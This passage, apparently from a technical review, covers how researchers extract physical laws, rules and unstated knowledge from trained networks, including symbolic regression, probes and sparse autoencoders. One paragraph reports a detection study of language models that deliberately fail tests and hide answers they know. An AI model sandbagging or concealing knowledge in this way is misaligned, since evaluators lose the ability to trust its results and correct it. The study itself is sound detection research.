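Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, used a network to break such searches into smaller ones. They took 100 formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and generated a table of 100,000 random cases for each. Their program then had to recover the formula from the table. One of the formulas is the gravitational force between two bodies. It depends on nine variables, which are the constant $G$, the two masses and three coordinates for each body:

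$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the bodies, which follows from their coordinates. The first coordinates of the two bodies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, matter only through their difference. To discover this, the program needs to shift both by the same amount $a$ and see whether the force stays the same:

$$f(x_1, x_2, \ldots) = f(x_1+a,\; x_2+a, \ldots)$$

The table almost never contains two rows that differ in exactly this way. A network trained on the table can estimate the missing value, so it serves as an oracle for membership queries. If the two values differ by less than seven times the network's error on held-out rows, the program replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their difference and starts again with one fewer variable.

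The program also tests whether a formula is a product of two parts that share no variables. If the two variables are $u$ and $v$, and $p$ and $q$ are fixed values of them, such a formula satisfies

$$f(u,v)\,f(p,q) = f(u,q)\,f(p,v)$$

If the network's outputs pass this test, the program uses them to solve for the first part. It then divides the recorded values by that solution and looks for the second part in the result, so the original data still constrain the final formula.

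The program's other steps, which need no network, use physical units to combine variables, fit polynomials, and try short formulas by brute force. Altogether, the program recovered all 100 formulas. Eureqa, a commercial genetic-programming package that fits formulas directly to the data, recovered 71 (68 according to the paper's conclusion). Of 20 harder formulas that Udrescu and Tegmark held back until they had finished tuning, their program recovered 18 and Eureqa recovered 3.

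Much of this advantage didn't come from the network. Udrescu and Tegmark report no run with the network switched off, but they list the steps that solved each formula, and only 7 of the 100 formulas needed a network step. Eureqa failed on all seven. It also failed on 22 others, which the new program solved by brute force or polynomial fitting, usually after using their units to simplify them. The network mattered more for the harder formulas, helping with 7 of the 18 that the program solved.

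The network also mattered more when the program had no information about units. The program still recovered 93 of the 100 formulas, but it relied heavily on the network, using it six times for the gravitational force alone. The network could therefore extract from the data much of what a physicist would know from the units. The physics was in the list of properties that the program tested for. The network's architecture contributed little, since it was an ordinary layered network that favored smooth functions. On another set of formulas, mostly arbitrary combinations of functions that lack the tested properties, the program's success rate fell to 66.7%, compared with 48.9% for Eureqa.

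Most formulas needed only 10 rows of data, but those that required the network needed between 100 and a million. Using the network also made the method more sensitive to noise. Almost half of the 100 formulas could still be found with random errors of 1% in the output, but none of the seven that needed the network could, and the formula for gravitational force could be found only with errors of 0.001% or less. The network's own errors act as extra noise, even when the data are clean. They also caused one of the two failures on the harder formulas, the one for the power radiated as gravitational waves. This formula is a product of separate parts, but a fifth power in the denominator spread the values so widely that the network's answers failed the test for separability. Finding the whole formula by brute force would have taken about two years.

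*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that an improved version is typically orders of magnitude more robust to noise. This version infers a formula's structure from the fitted network's gradients, which measure how the output changes with each input. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that automated symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates, and has trouble telling basic physical effects from noise.

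### Formulas from a network's messages

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues extracted the formula from inside the network. They simulated groups of four or eight particles under known forces, such as springs, electric charges and gravity, and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. In this network, one function, $\phi^e$, takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages to each particle, and a second function, $\phi^v$, turns the total into an acceleration.

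Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration. Nothing in the training data labels the forces, however, and the messages could in principle encode them in any way. Cranmer and colleagues explain why they need not be arbitrary. Ignoring mass, suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. Then the accelerations from single messages $e_k$ must add up to the acceleration from their sum:

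$$\sum_k \phi^v(e_k) = \phi^v\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

This makes $\phi^v$ linear in the messages. If each message also has as many components as the force, $\phi^v$ can be inverted, so each message must be a linear transformation of the true force, such as a rotated or stretched version.

The experiments compared four ways of training the network. The standard version had 100 message components and no constraint. The bottleneck version had only as many components as the simulation had dimensions, two or three. The other two started with 100 components and discouraged unnecessary ones by penalizing either the size of the messages ($L_1$) or how far noisy messages departed from a standard bell curve (KL). The table gives the prediction error for a force that falls off as $1/r$ in two dimensions, how well the main message components matched that force ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match), and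 how often symbolic regression recovered the law in eight simulations.

| Version | Prediction error | Match with true force | Laws recovered, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.069 | 1.000 | 8 |
| $L_1$ | 0.079 | 1.000 | 6 |
| KL | 3.5 | 0.796 | 4 |

Prediction error did not reliably indicate whether the law could be recovered. The standard network predicted about as well as the $L_1$ network, but its messages yielded no law in any simulation. The KL network's error was over 40 times as large, yet symbolic regression recovered the $1/r$ law from that network.

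Cranmer and colleagues chose the formula with the greatest proportional drop in error for each unit of added complexity. For a two-dimensional force that falls off as $1/r^2$, the formula $-184\,\Delta y/r^2$ had an error of 914. A slightly more complex formula, $-142\,m_2\,\Delta y/r^3$, had an error of 160. It has the right form for one component of the force, since $\Delta y/r^3$ is $1/r^2$ multiplied by the direction $\Delta y/r$.

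The researchers supplied some of the structure. They gave the formula search the distance $r$ and the displacements between particles, although the network had received only raw positions. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) notes that symbolic regression works best when the relevant variables are available and the search is known to include the right kind of formula. The researchers also had to specify the number of dimensions of the force for the bottleneck version, the only one that recovered every law. *SymTorch* (2026) reran several of these experiments with a version that prunes message components during training. This version found the number of dimensions automatically and predicted about as accurately as the bottleneck version.

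### Fitting the formula without the network

Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on a simulation, giving it the features of every particle, but it found nothing useful. One of its formulas for the acceleration of particle 2, in a group of six, does not contain that particle's own position. They conclude that direct symbolic regression is intractable for these problems.

Their explanation is that the network splits one search into two. Suppose an outcome depends on an unknown function of a sum, and each term of the sum is given by a second unknown function. If there are $10^9$ candidate formulas for each function, a direct search has to consider $10^{18}$ pairs. A trained network supplies the intermediate values, which the data do not contain, so the search can fit each function separately and consider only $2 \times 10^9$ candidates in total. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery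 of Physical Laws* (2026) likewise attributes the failure of one-step searches on complex systems to this combinatorial explosion.

The comparison doesn't isolate the network's contribution, though, because the graph network's architecture had a built-in assumption that accelerations come from a sum over pairs, and Eureqa's search did not. A fairer control would search directly for one formula for a pair of particles, sum it over all pairs, and score the result against the recorded accelerations. Only one function would be unknown, apart from the division by mass. If this search succeeded, the success would be due to the assumption about pairs, which came from physicists.

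The simulations had no added noise, so they don't show how well the method would work on real measurements. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) addresses noise by applying symbolic regression to a graph network's inputs and outputs instead of to the measurements. Another application, *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), recovered the exact form of a known rule for simulating how quantities flow between neighbouring cells.

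### A formula that outperformed its network

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem whose answer they did not know. Their data came from a simulation of dark matter, which gathers into clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. The data set had 215,854 halos with about 71 neighbours each.

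Only one of the network's 100 message components turned out to carry information. Fitting formulas to that component and to the second function gave, for halo $i$,

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

where $M$ is mass, $r$ is position and the $C$s are constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

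The hand-designed formula adds up the mass within a fixed radius of 20 distance units and has three adjustable constants, while the new one has seven. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is about 20, so beyond a certain distance, doubling the distance reduces a neighbour's weight by a factor of about a million. The new formula therefore also has an approximate cutoff radius, but its radius is fitted to the data. Fitting the radius may account for some of the new formula's advantage, and a simple check would have been to fit it in the hand-designed formula too.

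In a second test, they removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the removed halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089.

The formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted generalised better than their network, but the network supplied only the formula's form. They refitted the constants to the original data because two rounds of approximation had introduced errors. They then compared the refitted formula with the network and the hand-designed formula, but not with one found by searching the data directly. The test therefore favours the formula over the network but doesn't show that the network was needed to find it.

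### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A graph network has much of Newton's framework built in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a general-purpose network would arrive at Newton's law without that help. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the planets' positions as a sequence of tokens and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

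They then tested what the network would carry over to a new task by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 100 small data sets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. If training on orbits had given the network an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics, it should have made similar predictions for planets in similar physical states, but often it did not.

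In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true strength of the force in thousands of systems with one sun and one planet. They drew five samples of its predictions for further systems and used PySR, a symbolic regression program, to find a formula for each sample in terms of the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$.

| Source of the formula | Force proportional to |
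|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Sample 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Sample 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. When predictions are poor, a search for formulas will fit chance features of each sample and so return different formulas, just as greedy tree learners grow different trees from slightly different data. The table is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it does little to show that they followed another law.

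PySR recovered the correct law for all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to the predictions of a very simple model, so the search itself did not cause the failure. The simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted the force in a new case from the two most similar labelled cases. The force labels for fine-tuning also followed the law exactly, so anyone who had the masses and distances could have fitted the formula to them directly. In this experiment, the law was in the data but was lost when the data passed through the network.

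The simple model had an advantage because its inputs included the masses, while the transformer's included only positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have inferred it from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. The formula was still wrong, with a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

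Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor predictions in a smaller test. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, which were not identified as forces.

The orbits contained no deliberate noise, although rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values introduced small errors. The network's architecture seems to matter more than these errors. Vafa and colleagues point out that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

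### Two replies from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 coordinate values was a separate token with a random starting representation, so the network had to learn that neighbouring values are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't reliably calculate distances, let alone forces.

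Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the training inputs fixed this by training the network to correct for errors in its earlier predictions. A moderate amount of noise worked best, because too little left the errors uncorrected and too much obscured the orbit.

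They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear readout of its activations gave the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the result was reversed, at about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's law explains why two are enough. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

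$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) + a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the only thing left to learn is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

Limiting the network to two positions therefore builds in part of the answer, that the law involves only the present position and velocity. Liu and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption. The limit also made predictions worse, because a network that fits an ellipse to many points copes better with noise. Choosing the network with the most accurate forecasts would have meant choosing the less Newtonian one. The data were also simpler, because every orbit had the same sun. The force therefore depended only on position, and the experiment didn't test whether the network learned the role of mass.

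In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, networks learned a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory, as energy does. The researchers used this quantity to guide a second network that generated motion, but the guidance did not guarantee that the motion conserved energy.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning instead. They repeated the orbital experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to predict the force from its activations. On systems outside the training range, the readout's correlation with the true force was above 0.9, and symbolic regression recovered the inverse-square law. Methods that altered the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. They found that fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and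 rely on constants such as mass. The formulas that Vafa and colleagues published fit this account, since three of the five contain a mass but no distance.

The two replies give different reasons for the wrong formulas. Liu and colleagues argue that the original transformer never learned a good enough map of space to represent the force. Internò and colleagues argue that the transformer contained the information until fine-tuning damaged it. Both could be partly right, since a readout can correlate strongly with the force even if the network's map is somewhat blurred.

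Neither reply shows that a network can reveal a law to someone who doesn't already know what to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their linear readouts. Internò and colleagues trained theirs on the true forces, and anyone who has those values, the masses and the distances can fit a formula without a network. In one of their experiments on turbulent gas, they also recovered the rule that internal energy is about 1.48 times pressure (the true factor is 1.5). But pressure was one of the network's inputs and they had trained the readout on true energies, so fitting energy to pressure directly should give the same rule.

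## Outputs compared with internals in controlled tests

The dispute over the orbit-predicting transformer was about whether its activations contained a force law that its predictions did not follow. In principle they could. A network's weights and an input together determine every activation and output, so anyone with the weights can compute any answer the network would give. The weights therefore carry at least as much information as the answers. But training produced the weights, so they can't carry more information about the true law than the training data and any outside signals supplied. Inspecting the network can't add to that information, though it might still help in practice. An extraction algorithm that sees the weights might need fewer queries. It might also find intermediate variables. The outputs alone don't determine these variables, because two networks can agree on every input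 and compute their answers differently. Cranmer and colleagues relied on such variables when they fitted formulas to a graph network's messages. Finally, a network might encode something that its outputs don't express.

### Rules from weights and rules from answers

Craven compared a weight-based method with TREPAN on the same networks. He started from MofN, an algorithm Towell and Shavlik published in 1993. MofN groups the weights entering each unit into clusters of similar values and replaces each weight with its cluster's average. It then drops clusters that never affect whether the unit switches on, retrains the units' offsets, and rewrites each unit as a rule. In one of Craven's examples, a unit has two inputs with weights of 7.1 and three with weights of 2.5, and it switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 4.5. Either of the first two inputs is enough, and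 so are any two of the other three, so two short rules describe the unit.

Towell and Shavlik designed MofN for networks built from handwritten rules, whose weights start near 4, −4 or 0 and tend to stay clustered. Towell found that it did not extract small, accurate rule sets from ordinary networks. Craven therefore trained his networks with a penalty that Nowlan and Hinton had devised, which encourages weights to form clusters:

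$$C = \lambda E - \sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(w_i)$$

Here $E$ is the usual error and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The second term treats each weight $w_i$ as a draw from a mixture of bell curves $p_j$ in proportions $\pi_j$. A weight far from the centre of every curve increases the penalty, so training pulls the weights towards the centres. Craven called the combined method MofN-sws, for "soft weight-sharing", and tested it on the pronunciation task (NETtalk) and the promoter sequences. Accuracy and fidelity are in per cent, and the last two columns count how often features appear in a model.

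| Method | Accuracy, NETtalk | Accuracy, promoters | Fidelity, NETtalk | Fidelity, promoters | Mentions, NETtalk | Mentions, promoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 87.0 | 92.1 | – | – | – | – |
| MofN-sws | 83.0 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 662 | 120 |
| TREPAN | 84.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 72 | 120 |
| C4.5 rules | 79.9 | 86.5 | – | – | 467 | 47 |
| C4.5 trees | 80.9 | 83.1 | – | – | – | – |

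Access to the network's weights gave MofN-sws no advantage over TREPAN, which queries the network. The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, but TREPAN was significantly more faithful to the network on the promoter data, and its NETtalk trees were about a ninth the size of MofN-sws's rule sets. MofN-sws writes rules for every hidden unit, so its rule sets can grow with the network even if the concept is simple. It also treats each unit as fully on or off, which is only an approximation. Craven developed MofN-sws before TREPAN, and a stronger weight-based method might have done better.

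MofN-sws used no synthetic inputs but was still significantly more accurate than C4.5 on both tasks. Extraction can therefore transfer some of a network's advantage to a readable model using the weights alone. However, the comparison with C4.5 favors both extraction methods, because C4.5 can't use rules that count conditions. ID2-of-3+ can use such rules, and in Craven's main experiments it reached 85.3% on NETtalk by learning directly from the data, more than either extraction method achieved here.

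Removing the clustering penalty hardly changed the promoter results. The rules extracted for NETtalk were just as accurate without it, though they contained about 108 more conditions.

### What access to the weights can guarantee

Boix-Adserà approached the same question through theory. His definition of PAC-distillation keeps the goal of PAC learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must find a model of a simpler kind, such as a decision tree, that disagrees with the source model on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. But the algorithm receives the source model itself, including its weights, instead of only its labels for random cases. If the simpler kind of model can match the source arbitrarily closely, the algorithm needs only on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ cases. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, that is about 60 cases, up to a constant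 factor. This result ignores computing time, which access to the internals can reduce.

If a network's answer depends on only a few of its yes-or-no features, a method that only queries the network, without examining its internals, can quickly find those features and the rule, whatever the network's architecture. Decision trees are harder to find, because no known query method finds them in polynomial time.

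Boix-Adserà gets around this by assuming that useful features are linear in the activations. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of the network's activations on input $x$. A feature $g$ meets the assumption if some list of coefficients $w_g$, of length at most $\tau$, satisfies

$$w_g \cdot \phi(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

These features are the paths of the tree that the network has implicitly learned. For example, if the tree tests sex and then cholesterol, one path is the feature that equals 1 for men with high cholesterol and 0 for everyone else.

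In its first phase, the algorithm searches for paths. It starts with single conditions and fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to reproduce each one. It keeps the conditions that a probe can reproduce, extends each by one more condition, and probes again. In the second phase, it assembles the remaining paths into the tree that agrees most often with the network.

The search stays manageable because a network can represent only so many combinations in this way. For combinations of $k$ conditions, the number is at most

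$$2^{3k+4}\,\tau^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$$

which does not depend directly on how many features there are. The whole procedure takes polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely. For other distributions, the time can also grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

Boix-Adserà tested the method on 20 random trees with two to five levels and 100 yes-or-no features. He trained a network on examples from each tree and tried to recover the tree from the network. With the widest search, he exactly recovered every tree of up to four levels and four of the five trees with five levels. His version of the remaining tree was right on 97% of inputs. The search for a five-level tree used about 540,000 probes, out of some 2.5 billion possible combinations.

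These networks had therefore learned the trees' intermediate steps as well as their answers. But each network had seen between 100,000 and a million labelled examples, and the experiment included no tree fitted directly to them. A greedy learner might have recovered many of the trees from so much data, since the first test in a random tree often has some effect on its own. The theorem should be more useful for functions such as the parity of three switches, where a greedy learner fails. If a network that had learned the parity met the linear assumption, the probes could find the connected switches, as could 31 well-chosen queries, even though no single switch predicts the bulb.

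### Facts that a language model encodes but does not state

Researchers have looked for unexpressed knowledge mainly in language models. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure it. For a question $q$, they collect plausible answers, some correct and some wrong, and let a method $S$ score each one using information from the model. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs, each with one correct answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde a$, that the method ranks correctly:

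$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. Three of their methods use only the model's output probabilities. The first takes the probability of generating the answer, and the second adjusts it for the answer's length. The third shows the model the answer and takes the probability that it responds "True". The fourth method uses internals. It is a linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on the model's activations to tell correct from incorrect answers to other questions. The model has hidden knowledge, by their definition, if the internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

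One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The list contained two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the probability of generating them put the correct answer higher in three pairs, ranking by the probability of "True" did so in five, and ranking by the probe's score did so in all eight.

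Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%, for example. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

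The practical gain was smaller. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and using the probe to pick raised it to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to lists that lacked it, the probe's score rose to 32.0%, but that figure measures whether a model can recognise an answer the researchers supplied. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, so the probe recovered only publicly known facts that were probably in the models' training text.

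Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can be read from its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, while the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.89. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, though it always favored "yes". Requiring a larger difference to count an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's internals. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUC over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

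Gekhman and colleagues' measure depends only on how answers rank, which moving a threshold doesn't change, so a shifted threshold can't explain the gap they found. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models generated free answers, ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. None of Gekhman and colleagues' four scoring methods uses only the text, so some of the probe's advantage might come from the wording of correct answers.

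*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 2,150 facts with ten questions each and found that models often encode rare facts but cannot recall them. The paper suggests that the right prompt or context may elicit facts that otherwise seem accessible only through internals. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested this by giving a model only the first token (a word or part of one) of the correct answer. As a control, it used the first tokens of equally probable wrong answers.

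The case for examining internals is stronger when a model withholds an answer, for example by deliberately failing a test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which a suspect is shown the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The study gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their activations to identify the answer each model recognised. The method's balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87 for answers the models knew, and between 0.28 and 0.40 for unknown answers, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid its answer, but dropped to the level for unknown answers after researchers removed the knowledge from the model. This drop suggests that the method was detecting stored knowledge rather than clues in the questions.

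### Sparse autoencoders and networks that have learned nothing

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder offers a list of candidate concepts instead. It is a small network with a very wide hidden layer, which learns to compress a list of activations $h$ into a few active units and then reconstruct it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

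TopK sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative values that remain. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers call each unit of the hidden layer a latent. Because only a few latents are active at once, many respond to something people can name, such as mentions of living rooms. There may be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe the texts that activate each one. They then test whether a model can use the description to predict where the latent is active.

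A latent with a good description may reflect something the network learned, or only something in the text it processed. To separate the two, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks, which had learned nothing. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

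For the largest model, descriptions of latents from the random and trained networks scored about equally well, while descriptions from the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, descriptions from the random networks scored worse. High scores therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

Any particular concept is rare in text. Heap and colleagues suggest that the random networks' scores may arise because the networks preserve this sparse structure or because they strengthen it. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both explanations.

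The latents themselves did differ: those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while in trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well capture learned computations even though the usual scores fail to show it. They also cite work on chess games, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be a rare, separate item in the input, so it is less likely to be easy to find in a random network.

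### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder's latents help with a practical task, classifying text. They collected 113 sets of labelled texts, with labels such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained some classifiers on the latents computed from a language model's activations, and others on the raw activations with standard methods such as logistic regression.

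For a fair comparison, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each data set, once with the latents among the options and once without. Adding the latents made the average result on test data slightly worse. It also didn't help when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the latents did no better when labels were noisy and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUC of 0.99) but poorly after translation into French (0.64).

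An earlier study had reported a small advantage for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the latents use every token of a text while the baseline used only the last. The latents then outperformed the baseline on 19.6% of data sets, but this fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use every token.

Both methods in this comparison use the language model's activations, so it tests whether autoencoders are a good way to read internals, not whether internals contain anything the data lack. Two of the findings about the data sets come closer to answering the second question.

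In one data set, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that responded mainly to full stops did this fairly well. Kantamneni and colleagues traced its success to the ChatGPT texts being more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They found this flaw in the data through the latent, but could also have done so with logistic regression on the activations, or without a network by counting the final characters.

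The other data set consists of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and where it disagreed with the labels, the labels often looked wrong. Logistic regression pointed to similar errors. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, probably because the autoencoder had learned without the faulty labels. Here the language model contributed knowledge of grammar from its earlier training, which the labels lacked. In information theory, this knowledge is an outside signal, and the three voting models could supply it through their outputs alone.

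### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Finding which features of a text predict an outcome is closer to rule extraction. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, uses a pretrained model to convert each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the headline's meaning. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one in words as a hypothesis. One hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks, and another was that headlines containing a direct question to the reader get fewer.

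A latent may predict clicks well while its description does not, so Movva and colleagues proved a bound that resembles the one linking accuracy and fidelity. Let $Z$ indicate whether a latent is active and $\hat Z$ whether the described concept is present. The predictive strength $S$ of either one is the difference in the average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

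$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\}}$$

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. Suppose both are 90%, the latent and the concept each occur in a tenth of headlines, and the average outcome is 0.30 higher when the latent is active. Then $\delta$ is about 0.11, so the average outcome must be at least 0.19 higher for headlines with the concept than for those without it.

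On three real tasks (headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews), 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. Movva and colleagues also report relationships in the headlines and speeches that earlier detailed analyses had missed.

The labelled headlines already contained the relationship between surprise and clicks. HypotheSAEs trains the autoencoder without the click counts and uses them only to select latents. The embedding model contributed concepts, learned from other text, that make such a relationship easy to notice. In Xu and colleagues' terms, it made more of the information in the headlines usable. Once someone has stated the hypothesis, they can check it by sorting headlines by hand and comparing the clicks. The method also makes little use of a network's internals in the strict sense,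 because an embedding is the pretrained model's output.

In *Position*, the same five researchers (Peng, Movva and colleagues) try to reconcile these results with the negative ones. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts people have already named, but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. The claim about named concepts fits the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose classifiers always had a named target.

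*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, a method that works through language models' outputs. The models propose hypotheses and test them against the data. ExperiGen found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every data set size, and the computation it needed grew at a similar rate.

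## Discoveries reported from scientific and game-playing models

Claims about DNA, proteins, chess or disease are harder to check than hypotheses about headlines, and a network that predicts well can still lead researchers to a wrong claim. Four studies report findings that researchers drew from trained models in these fields, two mainly by querying the model and two by reading its activations. How much each model added depends on what data it had that its users lacked, what the researchers asked of it, what outside evidence supports the finding, and whether a direct analysis of the same data would have produced the same finding.

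### Spacing rules in DNA

Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by binding to DNA. Each recognises a motif, a short sequence of the bases A, C, G and T. Experiments had suggested that the arrangement of motifs also matters, but searches of whole genomes had rarely found rules for it. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) looked for such rules with a neural network called BPNet.

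The researchers first measured where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells, using a technique that locates a bound protein to within a single base. This gave 147,974 regions of 1,000 bases each. BPNet learned to predict the pattern of binding across a region from its sequence. On chromosomes held out for testing, it placed the peaks about as accurately as a repeat experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments.

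Avsec and colleagues trained BPNet only on measurements they had made themselves, so its users already had all the data it was trained on, as they would with a network trained on the 303 heart patients.

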